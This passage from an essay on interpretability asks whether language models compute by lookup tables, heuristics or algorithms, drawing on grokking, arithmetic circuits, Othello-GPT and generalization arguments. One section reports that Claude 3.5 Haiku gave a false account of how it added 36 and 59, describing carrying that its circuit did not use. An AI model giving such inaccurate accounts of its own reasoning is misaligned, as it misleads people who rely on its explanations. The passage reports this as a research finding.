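Later research has changed the explanation of grokking more than the account of the algorithm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose parameters grew throughout. This contradicts the idea that grokking requires weight decay to remove the memorized solution. Power and colleagues' division network hadn't used weight decay either. Varma and colleagues knew of such cases and suggested that ordinary training might also favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops networks from reducing their loss merely by scaling up their parameters.

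Weight decay still matters a great deal in practice. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations and found that they generalized sooner with more weight decay, and about four times as fast with twice as much data. The efficiency theory probably partly explains grokking in networks trained with weight decay, but it can't fully explain grokking in general.

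*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the picture of the memorization phase, using addition modulo 23 in a simpler network without attention. When this network had just memorized its training pairs, it could also answer them in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 after training on 3 + 5, but it failed on all other new pairs. It could do this because it first adds together the lists of numbers that represent the two inputs, and the sum is the same in either order. The memorized solution was already made of waves, in a messy form that the paper calls a "perturbed Fourier solution". Each unit began with a random mixture of frequencies, which grew at different rates until one dominated. The change from memorization to an algorithm was therefore partly a cleanup of existing waves. The parameters continued to grow as the network began to generalize,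 and weight decay became the stronger force only later.

He and his colleagues also explain how imprecise units can produce an exact answer. Each unit gives some support to the right answer and some to wrong ones, but the errors differ from unit to unit and largely cancel out. In an idealized network, the total support for 3 + 5 has a tall peak at 8 and two peaks half as high at 6 (3 + 3) and 10 (5 + 5).

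Further evidence for the algorithm comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), in which Sager and Vilimelis Aceituno trained networks on modular addition with several learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, although the circuits used from 60 to 99 percent of the units.

For multiplication modulo 113, researchers had seen no such pattern. The networks seemed to use all frequencies, as one would also expect if they had memorized the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from looking for the wrong waves. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents, as on a slide rule. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, they found a few clean frequencies and saw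 that the network was again adding on a circle. So when researchers find no algorithm in a network, as in the study of athletes and their sports, they may have used the wrong description.

### A small pair of Block's kind

Before the jump, the network gave wrong answers for most of the nearly 9,000 pairs it hadn't seen. This made it unlike Blockhead, which replies perfectly, and a behaviorist could tell it apart from the finished network by asking it a few sums. So the change during training doesn't by itself give Block an example of two systems that behave alike but differ inside.

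The finished network and a full table of all 12,769 pairs give the same answer to every question, because the network's average loss on unseen pairs is too low for it to have got even one of them wrong. One could make the table by running the network once on each pair and writing down the results, which is McDermott's unrolling on a scale small enough for a laptop.

This pair is better than Block's in two respects. The table is small enough to build, so nobody can object that it is physically impossible. And a longer test wouldn't tell the table and the network apart, as it would Blockhead and a person. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so it can't take any input that isn't in the table.

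The network and the lookup table reach their answers differently. For example, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 100 + 27 all equal 14 modulo 113. The network turns each pair into the same positions on its circles and uses those positions to choose the answer. The table stores 14 in three separate entries, so changing one would leave the other two as they were.

The pair shows that the difference in processing Block relied on is real, and that researchers can detect it when behavior doesn't reveal it. This doesn't refute behaviorism about intelligence, because no behaviorist would call something intelligent for getting 12,769 sums right.

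There is no good reason to call the network intelligent either. A pocket calculator also computes its sums, and the network can do less than a calculator. The network can't count, compare numbers or use a sum to solve any other problem. Block's psychologism doesn't imply that the network is intelligent, since it only rules out some kinds of processing as unintelligent.

Beckmann and Queloz more modestly say that a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorized facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. By this standard, the network, unlike the table, understands modular addition to some extent. Beckmann and Queloz also cite grokking as evidence against the view that language models are approximations of Blockhead. Nanda and colleagues trained their network to predict the next token, so its grokking is evidence that such training can produce more than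 a table. Researchers still have to examine a large language model to find out whether it has such a circuit for a given task.

The network has learned to add in the same sense as Levesque's reader of Book B, and it can do so without being intelligent. The table adds as well as the network only if adding just means giving the right sums. By that definition, a child who has memorized the answers to a test can add as well as one who has learned the method, at least on the questions in that test.

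## Heuristics between lookup and algorithm

A heuristic is a rule that gives right or nearly right answers on some range of inputs and fails outside it. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them works on most photographs of cows but not on a cow on a beach. An entry in a lookup table covers a single input, while the circle procedure for modular addition covers every input its network can take. Many of the mechanisms researchers have found in language models lie between the two.

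Heuristics also combine in their own way. In a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules each add something to the scores of the possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total:

score(*c*) = *h*₁(*x*, *c*) + *h*₂(*x*, *c*) + …

Here *x* is the input, *c* is a possible answer, and each *h* is one rule's contribution, which is zero if *x* is outside the rule's range. A table needs only one entry to answer a question. An algorithm has steps that use the results of earlier steps, as the tens column in school addition uses the carry from the ones. The rules in a bag can work in any order or all at once. Block's bag of tricks was a looser collection, since in a program like ELIZA a single keyword could decide the whole reply.

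### Neurons for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. These models treat each number in this range as a single token, so they don't receive the digits separately and can't simply calculate column by column.

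The researchers located the circuit by activation patching. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (six for addition, twenty for multiplication) copy the numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the problem. Feed-forward layers from the 16th onward then compute the answer there. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced all other activity with its average, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

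They then examined the individual units of the feed-forward layers, which are usually called neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the performance. For each of these, the researchers drew a grid with a cell for every pair of numbers and recorded how active the neuron was in each cell. Many grids had simple patterns:

- **Ranges.** One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those answers.
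- **Remainders.** One neuron responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digits.** One neuron responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place.
- **Equal numbers.** In subtraction, such a neuron raises the score of 0.

A fifth type, which occurs only in division, raises the scores of two to four unrelated answers. A program compared each neuron with a catalog of such rules and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the problems that most activated the neuron. It matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons it tested for each operation.

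Such rules can together produce an exact answer that none of them contains. Suppose three of them respond to 226 − 68. The first raises the scores of the 31 answers from 150 to 180. The second raises the scores of answers that end in 8, which in that range are 158, 168 and 178. The third raises the scores of answers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest total.

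Rules like these still involve a rough kind of subtraction. To detect that the answer is between 150 and 180, a neuron has to respond to the difference between the two numbers, which it can do by weighting the first positively and the second negatively. The rule is narrow because the neuron's output indicates only whether the answer falls in that range.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules supported the same answers. When the researchers removed neurons from several rules that covered the same problem, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

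Problems that the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than those it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. An algorithm such as school addition doesn't have this weakness, because a correctly executed step gives the right result without depending on the combined support of many rules.

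The 96 percent figure measures how well the circuit works, without relying on any description of what its neurons do. The 91 percent figure counts neurons that roughly match a rule. Neither figure measures how well a model would do if each neuron followed its rule exactly. Nanda and colleagues ran that kind of test when they replaced neurons with a trigonometric formula. The catalog also gives a neuron many chances to match, with 83 possible remainders for each number, although a neuron that fired at random would rarely reach a 60 percent match with most of these rules. The experiments that removed neurons are better evidence. They show that the neurons matter for the problems their rules pick out, but not whether the rules are the best description of the neurons.

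The researchers also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000, already relied on some of the final heuristics, and the model gradually acquired the rest by step 143,000. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, so this process differed from the change that Nanda and colleagues saw in grokking.

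### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing* to graph the features involved.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call some of the intermediate features lookup tables because they link a pair of properties, such as the last digits 6 and 9, to a property of the answer. The model has in effect memorized the table of single-digit sums.

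The two paths together give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to an estimate of 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The estimate has to be less than 5 from the true sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would give 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so there is nothing to carry.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call this a "coalitional computation" because each path supplies a constraint and neither could give the answer alone. It resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, with range rules on one path and digit rules on the other. But it is more structured than a set of independent rules needs to be, since some features pass their results to other features before the answer is computed.

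When asked how it had got 95, the model incorrectly wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the original answer in that conversation had the same features as before. The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums by a separate process. A judge in a Turing test who asked this model for its method would therefore get a sensible but false account of how it reached the answer.

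The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had begun at minute 6, so it was likely to end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

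This rule covers only one pair of last digits, but it works in sums, tables and citations. The model can also use the result of such a rule without stating it. To complete a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, it used features for 4 + 5 that normally promote the answer 9. The context led later features to use the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answered 27.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe what appears to be a very different mechanism. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent.

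They found that the models represent a number in two ways at once. Part of the internal activity grows steadily with the number, like a position on a line. Other parts repeat, like positions on circles that come round every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a generalized helix. It has nine components:

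*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in each sum, then restored only the helix's nine components for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored all the activity at that position. Nine components chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.1, and nine made from powers of the number raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

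They propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
4. Later layers read the answer from that helix.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 gives 6 + 9 = 15, which is at the same point as 5. The circle with period 5 gives 1 + 4 = 5, which is at the same point as 0, and the circle with period 2 gives an odd number. All three results fit an answer that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the answer is at 95, but neighboring numbers are less than four degrees apart, so in practice this circle indicates the answer's approximate size better than its last digit.

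The evidence is weakest for stage 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models represent the two numbers as helices and then their sum as another helix, but they couldn't isolate the computation that produces the helix for the sum. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network for modular addition, but they didn't find the models using them. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them. They also say that this method might be one of several that the models use together, and they found that the helix for the sum accounted for less of the processing in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

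### Two accounts of the same neurons

The two papers seem to contradict each other. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models don't use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark identify one that they do use. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Both studies included GPT-J, but it got only 23 percent of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues tested it with numbers up to 300 and no instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and found that adding instructions to the prompt improved the models' results considerably.

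Much of the remaining difference between the two accounts is in their level of description. One account treats a neuron that responds to every sum with a remainder of 2 on division by 5 as a remainder heuristic, while the other treats it as responding to one region of a circle with period 5. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could likewise be part of a slow wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves and switched off the other neurons, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

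In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how single neurons could produce such a calculation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. They had expected it to count round a circle of twelve, because it represents the months on one. When they copied the relevant activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave 14 (or sometimes 114, presumably because questions about months never need a hundreds digit).

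Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2 percent of that layer. The model uses largely the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, the model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward part, accuracy was still 86 percent.

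The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, many neurons look like heuristics. On questions about hours, one neuron multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the neuron responds most when both conditions hold. On its own, this is close to an entry in a small table of remainders. But each neuron also pushes the activity in a particular direction on the group's circle, by an amount that depends on how active the neuron is. For "four hours after 18:00", the pushes in each group add up to an arrow that points close to 22.

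The two accounts of addition in this model are therefore mostly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues describe what each neuron responds to, and the circles explain why the responses add up to the right answer. But the rules are probably related, because otherwise the neurons in each group would be unlikely to push in directions that combine correctly for so many pairs of numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix was less adequate for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation than for addition. The general statistical summary did better on those tasks. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a wider set of features, and found that roughly 45 percent of the neurons important to each operation are specific to that operation. A bag of heuristics may be a fair description of how these models multiply, even if it understates the method they use for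 addition.

Queloz and Beckmann say that Llama's circuit implements "a truly general and reliable algorithm". The circuit is general because it handles several kinds of question, but "reliable" is too strong. Feucht and colleagues tested sums of numbers up to 100, and the model often failed to convert the sum into the right answer. For example, it gave the wrong month for twenty months after October. When it gave the wrong month, it had still computed the right sum in 63 percent of their tests.

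Other recent work also finds more order than unrelated shortcuts would have. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that, in three small Llama models, neurons mostly keep the same type of heuristic whether a problem is in symbols, words or computer code, though less consistently for division. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. It also describes a model of long additions by Wen and colleagues, in which an internal signal represents the carry. The signal varies continuously, so a little noise can push it over the boundary between one digit and the next, and the resulting answers tend to be off by one. Neither a lookup table nor a machine that followed the school method exactly would make this mistake.

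All these results come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that those splitting numbers into single digits need extra steps to combine the digits.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

One drawback of arithmetic as a test case is that people disagree about what counts as the algorithm. A board game has fixed rules and a definite state after each move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs change color. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the color of every disc, and a single disc may change color many times.

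In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal Othello moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "C5", each a separate symbol, with no information about the board, the colors or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

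Even 20 million games are a tiny fraction of all possible games, but the researchers also tested directly whether the network was memorizing sequences. Othello has four possible first moves. They trained a new network only on games that began with three of them, which removed a quarter of all possible games, then tested it on games that began with any of the four. Its error rate was 0.02 percent. The network could still have seen some of the same board positions in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. But that wouldn't help a table of sequences, because it would contain none that begin with the missing move.

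The researchers then tried to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. A simple probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activity, misjudged more than 20 percent of the squares and did little better than on an untrained network. A more powerful probe misjudged only 1.7 percent in the seventh layer, compared with about 26 percent in the untrained network.

The simple probe failed because it had to sort discs into black and white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each square as empty, belonging to the player whose turn it is, or belonging to the opponent. A simple probe works well with these categories, which suit the task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. As with multiplication modulo 113, researchers missed a simple structure because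 they described it in the wrong terms.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity mid-game until the probe reported a different color for one disc. They had to repeat the change in each later layer because information about the real board otherwise returned. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and concluded that the internal board can control the output. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, got almost perfect results with simpler changes, based on the categories of own and opposing discs. The predicted moves were legal on the altered board, even though they didn't fit the moves the network had received.

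The result holds for more than one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and represented it in very similar ways.

### Rules for small parts of the board

None of this explains how the network computes the colors. In the summer of 2024, researchers in an AI safety training program studied Othello-GPT to find out. They concluded that it computes the board with many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the disc on B4 has probably changed color. As the activity passes through the layers, different rules strengthen and weaken the evidence for each color. The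 researchers' best guess was that the network's whole method is a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

The network's design makes a method like this likely. A programmer would write one loop that starts from the new disc and checks each of the eight directions. Othello-GPT applies the same parameters to every move in the list but can't share them between squares. A neuron that handles the fourth row does nothing for the fifth, so training has to build a separate copy of the rule for each place. The network also has only eight layers, while a game can last sixty moves, so it can't update the board after each move in turn, as a human referee would, and has to infer the discs' colors in fewer steps.

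The 2024 analysis is consistent with the earlier result. It concerns how the network produces its internal board, while Li and colleagues and Baldwin showed that the board affects the predictions. A bag of heuristics can produce an intermediate state that later layers can use much as an algorithm would.

### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can also predict well without a consistent internal model of its subject, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed possible turns, and usually found a valid route between two points they hadn't seen paired before.

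Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' behavior was consistent with any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a model with a map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should distinguish between them. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. Forcing the models to take occasional detours also made them much less likely to reach the destination.

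On the same tests, a network trained on random Othello games did very well, and one trained on championship games did badly. Expert players reach only a small and unusual set of positions, so training on their games may not force the network's rules to be consistent in other positions. The result for random games is some evidence that Othello-GPT's internal board isn't just a product of the probes.

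In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. They found nonsensical formulas rather than Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

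The orbit experiment is harder to interpret than the taxi experiment. A network could have an accurate, general method for extending orbits without using forces, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. Further training shows which quantities the network can easily reuse for new tasks, and force wasn't one of them. The taxi models, by contrast, failed at their original task when the route became unusual.

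### Looking ahead in chess

Chess, by contrast, provides some evidence that a network can do more than apply rules of thumb to the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. It could plausibly do this with a huge collection of heuristics about patterns of pieces.

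The researchers used puzzles in which the best first move makes sense only because of a later one. They found by activation patching that the network's choice depended unusually heavily on its activity at the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply. Some attention heads carried information from that square to the square of the first move. A probe could predict the later move with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line of play.

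A list of rules about the current position would not need to represent future moves as intermediate states. But the researchers selected puzzles that require looking ahead, and the network may well choose most of its moves in other ways. They also did not find a general search procedure that could look as many moves ahead as a problem required. The network seems to combine some look-ahead with heuristics.

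### Telling a bag from a table and an algorithm

A bag of heuristics differs from a lookup table because each rule contributes to many answers, and most answers depend on several rules. Deleting an entry from a table removes only one answer. When Nikankin and colleagues removed a type of heuristic, many answers lost some of the rules supporting them, but most were still correct. A bag of heuristics can also answer new questions if enough of its rules apply to them.

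School addition gives the right sum for any two numbers because each step is correct and the same steps apply to every column. A bag of heuristics is right only where it has enough rules and they outweigh the errors of the others, so someone has to check each region of inputs separately. A model can therefore subtract 68 from 226 correctly and still fail on a similar problem. A missing rule mostly affects inputs in its range, whereas a mistake in the carrying step affects every sum that needs a carry. By this standard, Llama's 28 neurons for addition are closer to an algorithm than to a bag of heuristics, since questions about numbers, months, weekdays and hours all rely on them.

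Othello-GPT is harder to classify. Its internal board is a general intermediate state, but local rules appear to fill it in. A complete set of such rules for an 8 × 8 board needs only 960, one for each possible combination of a square a player can move to, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A program that applied all 960 after every move would never make a mistake, and it would be reasonable to call it the ordinary algorithm for Othello with its loop written out in full. If some of the rules were missing and others were only usually right, the program would be a bag of heuristics. The network can't apply its rules move by move through a whole game, so it isn't the first kind of program, yet only about one in 10,000 of its predictions is illegal.

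## Generalization as the missing criterion

Othello-GPT predicted legal moves in games that began with an opening missing from its training data. Yetman uses this result in an argument that language models don't always work by lookup:

1. A lookup table can answer only the inputs it stores. As the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King put it, such tables "only give back what has been already put in".
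2. Some networks give correct answers to inputs unlike any in their training data. In other words, they generalize.
3. So those networks aren't acting as lookup tables, at least on those inputs.

Yetman argues against a view he finds in several recent papers. Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, described a language model in 2021 as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman points out that this may describe only the task of producing text that follows the patterns of the training data, by whatever method, or it may describe a specific method, drawing stored sequences from a table. He argues only against the second reading.

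Yetman stays neutral on whether language models think or understand, but the argument suggests that Block's missing "richness" might be the ability to generalize. Block guessed that this richness had to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and a system that has such principles should be able to apply them to new cases.

### A rotated color space

Yetman's other main example comes from Patel and Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They tested whether GPT-3, trained only on text, could name colors from their RGB codes, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt listed the codes and names of about sixty colors. Six were the primary and secondary colors, and the rest came from one part of the color space, such as the shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name a color from another part, such as navy blue.

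Many web pages list colors with their codes, so GPT-3 could have memorized the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole color space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This paired the names with different codes but kept colors that had been close together close together. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and calls it north. You would infer that west is "south". In a third condition, they assigned the names to codes at random, which destroyed the relations between colors.

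They ran a similar test with compass directions, using a grid of zeros with a single 1 to mark the direction. These are the percentages of cases in which one of the model's three most probable answers was right:

| Test | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, colors | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-3, compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), colors | 19% | 18% | 16% |

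GPT-3 did as well with the rotated colors as with the real ones, so it can't have relied on memorized codes. The smaller model hardly benefited from the structure of the space.

The scoring allows a simpler explanation, though. The main score counted any part of the right name as correct, although Yetman thinks that answers had to match exactly and that 34 percent may therefore be too low. "Blue" was thus a correct answer for navy blue, and the prompt always included plain blue. A model that just named the closest color in the prompt would often be right in the original and rotated spaces and wrong in the random one, which is the pattern in the table.

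This can't be the whole explanation. Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern, with lower scores, when they required the exact name. In the directions test, they showed the model examples such as north and east and asked for others, such as south and west, so copying the closest example would have failed.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its scores are poor by current standards. But Yetman's argument needs only some success that a lookup table can't explain, and GPT-3's results in the rotated spaces provide that.

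### Complete tables and training histories

None of this would expose Blockhead, because by stipulation its list has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, so no question is new to it. It can converse for only an hour, but Block describes variants without this limit. In one, the programmers keep adding to the strings during the test and reuse tape that the conversation has already passed. They never see the judge's remarks, so the replies still come from the machine. In another, each string loops back to its beginning after a thousand years, which might be enough to match people who can remember only two hundred years.

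Yetman could fairly reply that no real language model is like this. A table that covered every conversation would be far too big to exist, and the training data cover a tiny fraction of what people might type. On large domains, generalization is therefore good evidence that a real model isn't using a lookup table, but it isn't evidence on a small domain that the data already cover, such as the 12,769 sums modulo 113.

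A deeper problem is that generalization depends on a system's past as well as on how it works now. Three networks could have identical parameters and all add modulo 113 by the circle procedure. The first trained on 30 percent of the pairs and gets the rest right, so it generalizes. The second trained on every pair, so it has no new ones to be tested on. The third was never trained and has parameters copied from the first. Since all three perform the same computation on every input, they can't differ in intelligence if intelligence depends on internal processing, as Block holds. Yet only the first has generalized from examples.

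A finished network computes its sums in the same way regardless of what its mechanism would have learned from less data. That question is about the training method, so asking it would not remove the reference to history.

### Kittens and kites

Some critics accept that language models can handle new inputs but still call what they do retrieval. On one version of this view, a model is a fuzzy hash table, which sorts inputs into buckets by their features and returns the output stored for the bucket that fits best. Yetman illustrates it with a toy translator from English to French that compares pairs of letters. Its bucket for "cat" stores *chat*, and its bucket for "kitten" stores *chaton*. Given "kitty", for which an exact table would have no answer, the translator splits the word into ki, it, tt and ty, finds three of these pairs in the bucket for "kitten", and correctly returns *chaton*.

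Yetman replies that a fuzzy lookup table would be one way for a model to use representations, so it is not an alternative to his own view. The table's buckets are learned representations of features of the input, and the system works by comparing new words with them.

That may save Yetman's claim about representations, but then generalization no longer separates tables from other mechanisms. The toy translator generalizes, even though its only outputs are the two French words someone stored in it. It would also translate "kite" as *chaton*, because ki, it and te all belong to the bucket for "kitten". It got "kitty" right only because that word resembles "kitten" in meaning as well as spelling. Yetman's own conditions for a representation, which include a role in causing robust behavior, seem to require more than this.

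A fuzzy table would find it harder to pass a test that required new outputs as well as new inputs, because it can only return translations already stored in it, even when the input word is new.

### Three ways to reach a school

Heuristics generalize too, as Yetman shows with an example. Maha is driving her usual way home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she could also have tried every possible route until she found the school, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to lead there from anywhere in the area.

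If she had come home without them, that wouldn't prove she had no map. The map could have been slightly wrong, or construction could have blocked every route. Yetman concludes that no behavior proves how a system works, and treats tests such as the color study only as strong hints.

This is right about any single trip, but more information about her behavior would narrow the options. If the school is ten intersections away and Maha has three choices at each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 routes, so if she gets home within half an hour, she didn't try them all. The right-turn rule would fail if someone closed one of the streets or if she were in another city. The taxi models that Vafa and colleagues tested failed similarly when they had to take detours.

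However, such tests can only show that a rule covers more or fewer cases. Yetman gives the example of BERT, an early language model, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied partly on the rule that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. "The lawyer thanked the judge" would then follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did well on common tests, where the rule usually works, but failed a test designed to break the rule. Whether it generalized depends on the test, and Yetman accepts that robustness is always relative to a task and an environment.

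### Tracing answers to training documents

To tell whether a model has generalized, researchers have to know what it learned from. This is difficult for large language models, because their training text often includes the questions researchers use to test them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started from a model's answers and looked for the training documents that had contributed most to them.

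The direct way to measure a document's contribution would be to remove it, train the model again, and see how much less likely the answer became. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with influence functions. Leaving aside some details, the estimate is

influence ≈ **q** · H⁻¹**d**.

Here **d** describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and **q** does the same for the loss on the answer. If **d** and **q** point the same way, a training step that improves the model's predictions of the document also makes the answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss.

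Ruis and colleagues did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as when a library opened, and 40 simple mathematical problems. The problems included finding the slope of a line between two points and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

For the factual questions, one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. Yet for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in sampled documents outside the top 500.

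Documents that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions, and among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Many of the influential documents showed how to find a slope, in a formula or in computer code. At least one of these was among the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope problems in the larger model, and for 16 of them in the smaller one.

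The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and weren't retrieving answers. They concede that they sampled only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant.

A more serious possibility is that the stored answers were too common to detect this way. Many pages must contain 7 − 4 = 3, so removing one would change almost nothing, even if the model had memorized the fact. Repeated answers can sometimes be detected, since some of the factual answers appeared in several of the top 500 documents. Still, the low influence of pages with the right sums is weak evidence that the models calculated them. The influence of pages that explain slopes is better evidence, because those pages helped with problems whose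 numbers they didn't contain.

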